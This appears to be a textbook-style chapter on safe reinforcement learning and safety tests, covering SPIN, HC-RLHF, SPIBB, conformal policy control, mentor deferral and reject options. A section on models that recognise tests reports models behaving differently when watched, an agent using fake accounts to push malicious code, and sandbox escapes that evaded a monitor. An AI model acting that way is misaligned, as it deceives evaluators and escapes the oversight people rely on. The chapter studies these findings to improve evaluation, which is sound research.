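Often nobody can say in advance what will change. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, extrapolate from past changes instead. Their constraint concerns a future episode, where an episode is one complete run, such as a day of insulin treatment:

Pr(ρ(a(D), k + h) ≥ ρ(baseline, k + h)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ(π, i) is the expected return of policy π in episode i, k is the latest episode on record, and h is the number of episodes to look ahead.

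If the environment can change arbitrarily, past data reveal nothing about episode k + h. Researchers usually assume that the environment changes only a little between episodes, but Chandak and colleagues show that this assumption can be too weak to help. Let ε be the most that the probabilities of what happens next can change between episodes, summed over all outcomes of an action. Even if the rewards stay the same, their limit on how much a policy's expected return can change in one episode is

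γ R ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward for one step and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With R = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 99, on a scale that runs from −100 to 100.

They therefore make an assumption about performance itself: each policy's expected return follows a smooth curve over time. Their algorithm, SPIN, tests a candidate as follows:

1. For each past episode, it uses importance sampling to estimate what the candidate would have earned.
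2. It fits a curve to these estimates, built from sine and cosine waves, and extends the curve to the future episode.
3. It randomly flips the signs of the gaps between the estimates and the curve, fits a new curve, and repeats this many times. The variation among the new curves gives a confidence interval for the forecast. Statisticians call this the wild bootstrap.
4. It does the same for the baseline.
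5. It replaces the baseline only if the candidate's lower bound is above the baseline's upper bound. Each bound has an error level of δ/2.

An ordinary safety test is the special case in which the curve is a horizontal line. SPIN is quasi-Seldonian, as defined in the previous section, because the wild bootstrap's interval is guaranteed to reach the right error rate only as the number of episodes approaches infinity.

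Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with an algorithm that has a safety test but ignores change over time. One of their two simulations modeled a recommender system for a user whose interests vary with the seasons. They allowed an error rate of 5% and averaged the results over 1,000 settings of each algorithm. A violation means the algorithm chose a policy worse than the baseline, and the gain is the average improvement over it.

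| Speed of change | SPIN: violations | SPIN: gain | Change ignored: violations | Change ignored: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.0% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.28 | 19.8% | 0.12 |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.21 | 15.3% | 0.07 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.18 | 11.9% | 0.07 |

The algorithm that ignored change was most dangerous when conditions changed slowly. Fast change makes returns vary so much that the ordinary test rarely reaches the confidence needed to approve a policy, so the baseline stays in force. Slow change leaves the returns looking steady, so the test approves policies based on conditions that no longer hold. SPIN's violation rate stayed close to the 5% target but slightly exceeded it at the two higher speeds. When the researchers removed the safety test but kept the forecast, the rate rose to between 38% and 40% whenever conditions were changing.

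In the row without change, SPIN gained about a quarter less than the other algorithm because it forecasts. Chandak and colleagues measured the lost improvement but not the refusals that likely caused it. A curve can fit the data in more ways than a horizontal line can, so its forecast is less certain and fewer candidates pass. When conditions did change, SPIN gained more than twice as much as the other algorithm, so the extra caution was worthwhile in this simulation.

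The second simulation modeled a diabetes patient whose insulin sensitivity changed over time. Although the patient's trend did not fit the smoothness assumption exactly, SPIN kept its violations near the target. Its gain was similar to that of the other algorithm, which was unsafe.

SPIN does not cover sudden changes, such as damage to a robot or an upgrade of its sensors. It also requires that the policy's own actions do not cause the change. That excludes a bank whose lending rule affects who applies for a loan next year, and a chatbot whose users keep looking for wordings that get around its safety training.

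### A safety test for language models

Chittepu and colleagues assume in their algorithm, HC-RLHF, that the prompts a language model receives in use come from the same distribution as the prompts in the test. They point out that this assumption may fail, because harmful requests that were rare during training may become common and users may rephrase requests to avoid detection.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training steers the language model towards responses with high predicted rewards. HC-RLHF builds on an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which uses two separate judgements about each pair. One is which response is more helpful, and a reward model learns to predict it. The other is which response is more harmful, and a cost model C learns to predict that. The cost model gives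 each response a score such that

Pr(people judge A more harmful than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(A) − C(B))).

HC-RLHF then follows the search-and-test procedure described earlier. During the search, it trains the language model for high reward without letting it drift far from the original model, and under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of the cost ≤ τ

For the safety test, the algorithm generates a response to each held-out prompt and scores it with the cost model. It returns the trained model only if a t-test upper bound on the average cost is at most τ.

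The number K controls the pessimism:

K = 4t₁/√B + 2t₂/√m

B is the number of responses in a training batch, m is the number of test prompts, and t₁ and t₂ are the constants that a t-test would use for samples of those sizes. Chittepu and colleagues chose the multipliers 4 and 2 because they worked well in experiments. If B is 128, m is 4,000 and δ is 0.1, then K is about 0.5, so training has to keep the average cost half a standard deviation below the limit. The final test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations. The margin is much larger in training to allow for overfitting during the search. The algorithm adjusts the weight of the penalty for exceeding the limit as training proceeds, so the user doesn't need to do the search for λ described earlier.

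The printed version of the algorithm appears to contain an error. It compares the bound on the average cost with zero, but the proof requires comparing it with the limit τ. The two tests are the same when τ = 0, but with a stricter limit of τ = −9, the printed test would pass a model whose average cost is −5.

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small open models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B) with HC-RLHF and, for comparison, with Safe RLHF, using the same reward and cost models. The cost model rated 97% to 99% of the HC-RLHF responses as safe. The pessimistic limit did not make the responses less helpful, as measured by the reward model. When both methods gave a safe response, the HC-RLHF response had the higher reward 70% of the time for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% of the time for Qwen2.5-3B.

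Those scores come from the same models that guided the training. For a more independent check, the researchers had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compare responses to 100 new prompts from LLaMA3.2-3B trained with each method. It judged the HC-RLHF response less harmful for 46 prompts and the Safe RLHF response less harmful for 29, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time, so this is modest evidence of an improvement. GPT-4o-mini also judged the HC-RLHF response more helpful for 55 prompts and the Safe RLHF response more helpful for 30.

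The researchers tested the guarantee directly in 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, using τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. In each trial they drew a training set of 1,000 records by resampling their data, then checked the result on a large held-out set. Every candidate passed the safety test and was safe. If the trials were independent, zero failures in 30 would put the true failure rate below about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the 10% allowed. The resampled data sets overlap, so the evidence is weaker.

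No unsafe candidate reached the safety test in the trials, and the algorithm never returned "No Solution Found". The trials are evidence that pessimistic training produces low costs, but they don't measure how reliably the test would stop a bad model or how often it would reject a good one.

In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained LLaMA3.2-3B with 72,000 records and tested it with 4,000 more, for limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits. Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but it met the usual limit of zero without a test. Each result comes from a single run, which the researchers acknowledge cannot establish a failure rate.

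### What a certified cost score leaves open

When HC-RLHF returns a model, it certifies that the model's average score from a learned cost model is below a limit. That score is a proxy for harm and can differ from real harm in several ways.

The cost model may be wrong about some responses. Held-out prompts protect against luck in the choice of prompts, but the same cost model scores the search set and the test set. If it gives too low a cost to dangerous medical advice written in a reassuring tone, training may push the language model towards such advice, and fresh prompts will produce the same misleadingly low scores. In an appendix, Chittepu and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for rewards, where the predicted reward can keep rising as training continues while the real quality of the responses falls. Having people judge the test responses would remove this weakness from the test,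 but several thousand careful judgements for each candidate are expensive.

The limit of zero may also not separate harmless responses from harmful ones, because the formula for learning costs uses only the difference between two scores. If the cost model added 5 to every score, it would predict the same preferences, but a language model with an average cost of −3 would exceed the limit. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that push the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so nothing in their training objective sets the border at zero. The finding that 97% to 99% of responses were safe is uncertain for the same reason. A user would have to set τ by looking at the scores of responses that people have already judged.

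The scores also measure severity poorly, because they reflect how consistently people would judge one response to be worse than another, not how much damage a response would do. A difference of 10 between two costs already means that people would pick the same response as more harmful 99.995% of the time. A difference of 1,000 would barely improve that prediction, so training does little to make the cost model score a catastrophic response much higher than one that is obviously offensive but no worse.

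A policy can also pass the test and be unsafe because the constraint limits the average cost, not the number of harmful responses. Suppose 98% of a model's responses have a cost of −5 and 2% have a cost of +20. The average is −4.5. With 4,000 test prompts, the upper bound is about −4.4, so the model passes easily at τ = 0. If it gives a million responses a day, 20,000 of them are harmful, even though the guarantee holds.

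Rare harms may not appear in the test data, as in the t-test example in the previous section. A catastrophic response to 1 prompt in 10,000 would barely change even an exact average. If every other response had a cost of −5, the catastrophic one would need a cost of about 50,000 to bring the average up to zero. The final test certifies only the average, although the pessimistic limit in training penalises variation in costs, which discourages some extreme responses.

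A user who worries about severe harm can choose a different g, such as the probability of a severe response minus a tolerated rate ε. Curcio and colleagues constrained their walking robots in this way. At δ = 0.1, a test with 4,000 responses and no severe ones certifies a rate below about 6 in 10,000. Certifying a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 23,000 responses with no severe ones, and a single severe response among them would make the algorithm return no policy. This constraint matches the user's concern much better than a constraint on an average does. A person or a model still has to identify the severe responses, and if a learned cost model does this, the test won't count the ones it misses.

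### Corrupted data and models that recognise a test

*Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) showed that corrupted data can let an unsafe policy pass safety tests of this kind.

Even with genuine data, a policy may behave differently in use than it did in the test. The insulin rule from the first section cannot, because it gives the same dose whenever the blood sugar reading and the carbohydrate content are the same. But a dosing rule that also used the date could be safe on every test record and dangerous from next month on, without any intention to deceive. A language model's input contains far more information than a date, and may include many signs that distinguish a test from ordinary use.

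Recent models notice signs that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a Chinese news report about it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). According to the news report, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its AI agents wrote down much less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

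A held-out test estimates how harmful the model is under test conditions. If the model is more careful under those conditions than in ordinary use, more test data will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number, and a stricter δ will not correct it. In an extreme case, a model might suspect an evaluation in 96% of test cases and never in ordinary use. If it causes no harm in those cases and behaves in the other 4% as it does in ordinary use, the harm rate in the test will be one twenty-fifth of the real rate.

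The 96% figure doesn't show that anything like this happens, because a model can suspect or even conclude that it is being tested and act no differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema argues that the effect on behaviour is what matters for safety, and that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of its size or direction. Anthropic did report that 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavioural audit scored 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. By Anthropic's definition, such a score means that signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice it made. cheema finds the wording so confusing that even the prevalence remains unclear. The choice might also have been minor, or have made the behaviour worse.

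In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. The two explanations have opposite implications for releasing a model, because only improved training would carry over to situations that do not look like tests.

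Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran simulated versions of the July evaluation. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A policy's awareness that it is in a safety test can therefore be good reason to doubt an acceptance, but it is little reason to overturn the algorithm's refusal to return that policy.

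How much to doubt a passed test depends on where the test cases come from. If developers draw them at random from ordinary use and run the model with its normal instructions and tools, the model can't tell test cases from ordinary ones. It might still suspect a test, but it would do so just as often in ordinary use, so the test would measure its ordinary behaviour. The 96% figure comes from an alignment evaluation, not from a random sample of everyday prompts, so it doesn't refute held-out tests in general. It also isn't direct evidence about the much smaller models in the HC-RLHF experiments.

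Such a sample is easier to obtain for a chatbot than for an agent that sends emails or changes software. Testing an untried agent on real accounts could cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent, so evaluators build simulated environments, which may contain clues that the agent is being tested. Developers can partly compensate by monitoring the agent after release, but monitoring has also become less dependable. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and it declined to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught almost all the attempts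 that required the most complicated actions.

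## What runs when no policy is returned

When an algorithm returns "No Solution Found", a patient still has to take insulin before the next meal and a bank still has applications to decide. Returning no policy formally satisfies every constraint, but it is only as safe as whatever makes those decisions instead.

### Acceptable, harmful and missing baselines

The fallback was acceptable in the insulin simulation because a physician had set the dosing ranges, so a refusal delayed an improvement but left the patient no worse off than before. In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues allow the baseline to be something the algorithm could not have returned, such as a physician's judgement or a committee's habits, as long as people can go back to it. Insulin pumps that return control to the patient rely on this kind of fallback.

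A baseline can also be harmful. Suppose a university already selects students with one of the standard prediction methods that underpredicted women's grades in the Brazilian grades experiment. If a Seldonian algorithm with that experiment's limit on gender bias finds no solution, the university keeps a model whose bias is more than five times the limit.

The harm that results from refusing a candidate policy depends on how the user wrote the constraint. Suppose the baseline treatment rule harms 10% of patients, a candidate harms 6%, and the constraint sets a fixed limit of 5%. The algorithm should refuse the candidate, which leaves the baseline running and harms 4 more patients in every 100 than the candidate would. A constraint that compares the candidate with the baseline would allow the change, but it becomes looser as the baseline gets worse. If the baseline comes to harm 20% of patients,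 a candidate that harms 19% meets the constraint. A user who suspects the baseline can also test it against the fixed limit and treat a failure as a reason to repair or replace it, whether or not the candidate is accepted.

The hardest case is one with no baseline. A hospital facing a new disease has no established treatment to go back to, and choosing to withhold treatment has its own death rate. Thomas and colleagues concede that their framework may not be viable in this situation. The hospital can still use the data to choose the treatment that looks least harmful, but it cannot insist on strong evidence of safety before it acts. It could also include "no treatment" among the policies it tests, so that its harm is measured too.

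### Copying the baseline where records are scarce

A bank may have thousands of records for common types of applicant and a handful for rare ones. An algorithm that must accept or reject a whole policy can lose a well-supported improvement for the common types because the rare ones are uncertain. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid this by deciding separately for each combination of situation and action. Their method, SPIBB, works as follows:

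1. Count how often each action appears in the records for each situation.
2. Choose a threshold N, and mark every combination with fewer than N records as uncertain.
3. Give each uncertain action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
4. In each situation, give all the remaining probability to the action with the highest estimated return among those with enough records.

The algorithm estimates returns using a model of the environment fitted to the data. These estimates include the later consequences of an action, so the algorithm repeats step 4 until the policy stops changing.

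This invented example covers one situation that occurs 400 times in the records, with N = 50. The relaxed version is a variant discussed below.

| Action | Records | Baseline probability | Estimated return | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.50 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 140 | 0.35 | 7 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C | 40 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 20 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 0 |

A conventional algorithm would always choose C, based on 40 records. SPIBB shifts A's probability to B, because it has enough data on both, and leaves the probabilities of C and D unchanged. If all four actions had fewer than 50 records, SPIBB would copy the baseline in this situation but could still change the policy in others.

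D looks like the worst action from its 20 records, yet SPIBB keeps taking it 5% of the time. The relaxed version of SPIBB can lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it above the baseline's. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes this version as taking all the probability away from uncertain actions that look worse than the alternatives. Laroche and colleagues could not extend their safety proof to it, but in their experiments it was safer than the original and usually performed better.

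The proof for the original version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is below the baseline's by no more than

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) √((2/N) ln(2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ)) − estimated gain.

V is the largest possible size of a return, γ is the discount factor, |X| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, and the estimated gain is the improvement over the baseline in the fitted model. The formula is extremely conservative. For a grid with 25 positions and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95, δ = 0.05 and returns between −1 and 1, a threshold of 50 gives a permitted loss of about 81 before subtracting the gain, even though no policy could lose more than 2. Reducing the permitted loss to 0.1 without counting on any gain would take about 33 million records for each combination of situation and action.

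Part of the problem is the term 2^|X|, which accounts for the possibility that any situation could follow any other. With 1,000 situations instead of 25, this term raises the required number of records about 28-fold. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightens the bound by rewriting each step of the environment as a chain of steps with two possible outcomes each. This changes only the proof, not the algorithm, and the number of records needed per combination then grows with the logarithm of the number of situations. The paper also notes that practitioners treat N as a setting to tune because the usual bound requires so much data. With a tuned N, the algorithm is still a sensible precaution but gives no usable guarantee.

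The experiments support SPIBB more strongly than its bound does. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets for each of several small simulated environments and measured the average result and the average of the worst 1% of runs. On randomly generated environments, SPIBB did better than the existing methods on both measures. Two of those methods include an all-or-nothing safety test, which their policies failed every time. Used as designed, these methods would always have kept the baseline, so the researchers scored their policies as if they had passed. The 2015 algorithm of Thomas and colleagues did best with δ set to 0.9, where its safety test offers little protection.

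SPIBB's guarantee is about total return relative to the baseline, so it suits cases where the baseline is acceptable. If the baseline does harm in rare situations, SPIBB copies that harm, because it follows the baseline where it has few records.

### When the old rule never varied

More records would not always help. The insulin program could compare dosing settings because the patient used a different pair each day. Many public rules always treat the same case the same way, because officials want them to be predictable and open to inspection. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, study one such rule, the Public Safety Assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, receive when deciding whether to release people awaiting trial. It adds up points for factors such as prior convictions, and flags an arrestee as at risk of new violent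 crime if the total is 4 or more. Importance sampling is useless here because the records contain no flagged arrestees with 3 points and no unflagged ones with 5.

The researchers assume a limit on how much outcomes can differ between similar people. For instance, the effect of a flag might change by no more than a set amount for each extra point. Combined with the data, this limit gives a range of possible outcomes for each untried action. The algorithm scores every new rule by its worst case within those ranges and picks the rule with the best score.

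Suppose 90% of arrestees with 5 points, who all get a flag, commit no violent crime. If that share could be anywhere from 85% to 97% without a flag, the algorithm keeps the flag, because removing it could make things worse. If it could be anywhere from 92% to 97%, the algorithm removes the flag. The old rule's results are directly observable, so with unlimited data and a correct assumption, the chosen rule cannot do worse than the old one on average. But it can do much worse than the best possible rule. In one constructed example, the chosen rule improved average outcomes by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best rule.

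With limited data the guarantee is weaker. If the assumption is correct, then with probability at least 1 − α − δ the new rule is worse than the old one by no more than

8C × R + 14C √(ln(1/δ) / n),

where 1 − α is the confidence level of the ranges, n is the number of cases, C is the largest utility at stake, and R measures how easily the set of possible rules can fit random noise. The study had 1,891 cases. With δ = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.56C, so at this sample size the theorem permits a loss of more than half the largest utility.

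The data came from a trial that randomly determined whether the judge saw the assessment. This allowed the researchers to make assumptions about the effect of showing it, which are weaker than assumptions about the outcomes themselves. They set the confidence level at 80% and then looked for a better threshold for the flag. The answer depended on how bad a new violent crime is compared with an unnecessary flag:

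- If a crime costs between 1 and 11 times as much as a flag, the new threshold is 6 points, which removes 95% of the flags.
- If a crime costs 11 times as much or more, the threshold stays at 4.

The change could only be towards leniency. The estimated effects for people without flags hardly varied with their points, so the researchers assumed that they would vary little above 4 points too. For people with flags, the estimates differed sharply between those with 5 points and those with 6, so the estimated range for the effect of flagging someone with fewer than 4 points included every possible value. The researchers allowed the effects to vary by up to three times the largest jump between neighbouring estimates. No data from this system can check that rule of thumb for people who never received the other treatment, but the researchers found that other reasonable choices gave similar results.

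Other parts of the system were harder to improve. When the researchers changed the points for each risk factor instead of the threshold, the algorithm returned the original points once they treated a crime as at least five times as harmful as a flag. When they counted the harm of the judge's actual bail decisions, they found no change that met any positive confidence level. The table that turns the other risk scores into a recommendation on cash bail also stayed the same, except in the extreme case where a violent crime is treated as no more harmful than a bail recommendation. Some of the table's cells had data from only two or three cases.

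Keeping the table is reasonable for someone who trusts it, but it is not evidence that the table is good, because the algorithm would have kept a bad table for the same reason. A rule that never varies produces no evidence about the alternatives, so this method can leave a harmful rule in place indefinitely. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all arrestees, and the researchers point out that a new rule could meet it while making some groups worse off.

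### Limiting how far a new policy can depart from a safe one

SPIBB and the pretrial method restrict the search for a policy. Prinster and colleagues take a policy that somebody has already trained and restrain it when it acts. Their method, conformal policy control, caps the new policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

restrained policy ∝ min(new policy, β × safe policy).

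For example, suppose the safe policy chooses three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the new one with probabilities 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. With β = 2, the capped values are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20. The third action becomes four times as likely as under the safe policy, instead of twelve times. A β of 0.1 gives the safe policy, and a β of 12 gives the new one.

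The user sets a tolerated average loss α, and the algorithm chooses β from records collected under the safe policy:

1. Start with the smallest β.
2. Reweight the records to estimate the average loss of the restrained policy, as in importance sampling.
3. Add an allowance for the next, unseen case, on the assumption that it will have the worst possible loss.
4. If the total is at most α, move to the next larger β. Otherwise stop and use the last β that passed.

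If 99 records and the unseen case have equal weight, and a violation counts as a loss of 1, 4 violations give a total of (4 + 1)/100 = 5%, which just passes at α = 0.05. With 5 violations, the total is 6% and the search stops. It stops at the first failure even if a larger β would pass, because a lucky estimate later in the search could make an unsafe policy look acceptable. If no β passes, the safe policy runs.

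The method needs a safe policy whose true average loss is at most α. Prinster and colleagues argue that this is a mild requirement, because a user who knows little can set α high and start with any reasonable default. This would give the hospital with a new disease a baseline, but the guarantee would permit a great deal of harm. The algorithm can at least check the safe policy by testing whether the records from it meet the limit at the smallest β.

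The theorem states that the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if one record were replaced. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The theorem assumes exact weights, which require a sum over every possible ordering of the data. The researchers use an approximation in practice, so their experiments do not have the full guarantee. They also assume that the situations the policy meets keep coming from the same distribution.

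Unlike a Seldonian guarantee, this one limits the average loss over all the data sets that the algorithm might receive. Suppose the tolerated rate of harm is 5%. A procedure that deploys a policy with a 50% rate of harm on one data set in ten, and a harmless policy otherwise, averages 5% and meets the limit. It violates a Seldonian constraint with δ = 0.05 because it deploys an unsafe policy on 10% of data sets. Conversely, a Seldonian algorithm is allowed to return a policy that always does harm on 5% of data sets and one with a 5% rate of harm on the rest, which averages almost 10%. A user who fears one disastrous deployment has more reason to want the Seldonian guarantee, while a user who makes many small deployments may care more about the average.

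The practical advantage of conformal policy control is that it can use a policy that would fail a safety test. Prinster and colleagues tried it in three settings:

- In the first, a program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, under an artificial constraint on which records were allowed. The method kept violations at the 20% target while the program's predictions improved, and in some cases they became more accurate than without the constraint.
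- In the second, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals soon became unusable. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.
- In the third, a search for the highest point of a mathematical function, violations stayed well below a 40% target. The same search without control exceeded the target at all three settings tested and found solutions that were no better, or slightly worse.

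In all three, a violation meant a wasted or disallowed attempt. Tolerances of 20% to 60% are reasonable for such failures but would be unacceptable for most injuries to patients. The results show that restraint need not reduce performance, but they provide little evidence about how the method behaves when the tolerated loss is very small and the records contain few violations.

### Handing control to a person

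The fallback can also be a person who takes over while the system is running. Policies trained to abstain on single cases also hand over to a person, but the agents below keep learning from the person's answers, and there are proofs of how their need for help declines.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. The agent keeps a set of models of how the world might work and updates their probabilities as it observes more. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold, then picks the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. A higher threshold makes the agent more pessimistic because it considers more models. At any step, the agent can let a mentor act instead, which may be a human or an existing policy that people consider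 safe.

The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a sufficiently pessimistic agent does not cause an event of a kind that has never happened before. The designers do not need to list such events in advance. Past observations cannot rule out a world in which an unprecedented event leads to the lowest possible reward, so a plan that would cause one has a very low worst-case value. This works only if the agent's collection of models includes such worlds and a correct model of the real one. The second theorem states that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero.

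The protection depends on how careful the mentor is. The first theorem covers only unprecedented events, so if the mentor has already caused something dangerous, the theorem does not rule out the agent causing it again.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how much help an agent needs. Most learning algorithms with proven performance try everything at least once, which is no use if one mistake can be fatal. In the paper's model, each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. Small risks accumulate quickly. An agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

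They first show that, without further restrictions on how the mentor behaves, any algorithm either keeps asking for help in a constant share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They then show that an algorithm can avoid both outcomes under two assumptions. What the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a very similar one, and the mentor's behaviour must follow a pattern simple enough for an ordinary online learning algorithm to learn if mistakes were harmless. Their agent asks for help when it is considering an action it has not seen the mentor take in a sufficiently similar situation. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which it asks for help and its shortfall in safety relative to the mentor both approach zero.

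*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut and colleagues (2025), extends the positive result to environments where actions change what happens later and some changes cannot be undone. The total number of requests for help and the total shortfall in reward both grow more slowly than the number of steps, but the agent can still make many requests. If requests grew as the number of steps to the power 0.75, for example, the agent would ask 1,000 times in its first 10,000 steps (10%) and about 32,000 times in its first million (about 3%).

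These theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they guarantee little if the mentor is bad at the task. They also assume that the mentor responds whenever the agent asks, and that the mentor's answers do not get worse as requests become rare. A physician who reviews insulin doses once a day could respond to every request. A person supervising a self-driving car might have only a second to respond, and if they don't answer in time, the car has to act without a baseline.

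## Declining one case at a time

A program that reads scans for tumours may be reliable on most of them and barely better than guessing on the rest. If a radiologist is available, the program can decide the easy cases and abstain on the hard ones. This keeps the benefit of its reliable readings, which rejecting the program would lose, without accepting its errors on the hard scans. The designer has to choose which cases the program should abstain on.

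### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the classical rule for when to abstain in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct decision and c for an abstention. If the most probable label for a case is wrong with probability r, the expected penalty for deciding is r, so the program should abstain when r is greater than c. The penalties add up and no case affects another, so choosing the option with the smaller expected penalty in each case also minimises the expected total.

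If an abstention is c times as bad as an error, the program should abstain when its probability of error is above c. For example, when c is 0.1, one error is as bad as ten abstentions. A program that classifies tumours should then answer "malignant" if the probability of malignancy is above 0.9, answer "benign" if it is below 0.1, and abstain in between. If c is 0.5 or more, a program with two labels never needs to abstain, because the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

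Here is an invented batch of 1,000 scans, with c = 0.1:

| Scans | Probability of error | Cost of deciding | Cost of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2% | 12 | 60 |
| 200 | 8% | 16 | 20 |
| 150 | 20% | 30 | 15 |
| 50 | 40% | 20 | 5 |

Under Chow's rule, the program decides the first 800 scans and abstains on the other 200, for a total loss of 28 + 20 = 48. The loss would be 78 if it decided every scan and 100 if it abstained on every scan.

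The rule also works when some errors are worse than others. The program then abstains if every label has an expected loss greater than c. For example, suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 1, a false alarm has a loss of 0.2, and c is still 0.1. If p is the probability of malignancy, the expected loss is p for "benign" and 0.2(1 − p) for "malignant". Both exceed 0.1 when p is between 0.1 and 0.5, so the program abstains only in that range.

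The cost c has to include the errors of whoever takes over. If a radiologist's time is worth 0.02 per scan and the radiologist misreads 8% of the scans, c is 0.10. If the radiologist misreads 30% of the hardest scans, c is 0.32 for those, so the program should decide a hard scan itself when its own probability of error is 20%.

Chow's rule assumes that the program has the true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. Small errors are often harmless, though, because the rule depends only on which side of a threshold a probability lies, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.9, so an estimate of 0.97 leads to the right decision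 if the true probability is 0.92, but not if it is 0.85.

### Limiting the error rate among decided cases

Often nobody can say what an abstention costs. A user can instead work with two measures. Coverage is the share of cases that the program decides, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases:

selective risk = average of (loss if the program decides, 0 if it abstains) / coverage.

In the example, the program's coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 28/800, or 3.5%, compared with an error rate of 7.8% if it decided every case. The user can set a limit on selective risk and ask for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The program decides a case if the expected loss is below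 a threshold, abstains if it is above, and may choose at random if it is exactly at the threshold.

A limit on selective risk can lead to a very different threshold from Chow's rule. With a limit of 5%, the program in the example can decide the 800 easier scans and 80 of the 150 scans with a 20% probability of error. That makes 28 + 16 = 44 errors in 880 decisions, exactly 5%. The easy scans keep the average low enough for the program to decide hard ones that Chow's rule would send to the radiologist. A user who wants no patient to face a 20% risk of error needs a limit for each case, not on the average.

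Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to set the threshold for a neural network that somebody has already trained. Their method needs a confidence score for each case, such as the largest output of the network's last layer, and a set of held-out cases with known labels:

1. Sort the held-out cases by confidence and try a threshold in the middle.
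2. Count the errors among the cases above the threshold, and compute an upper confidence bound on their true error rate.
3. If the bound is below the limit, lower the threshold to include more cases. Otherwise raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time.

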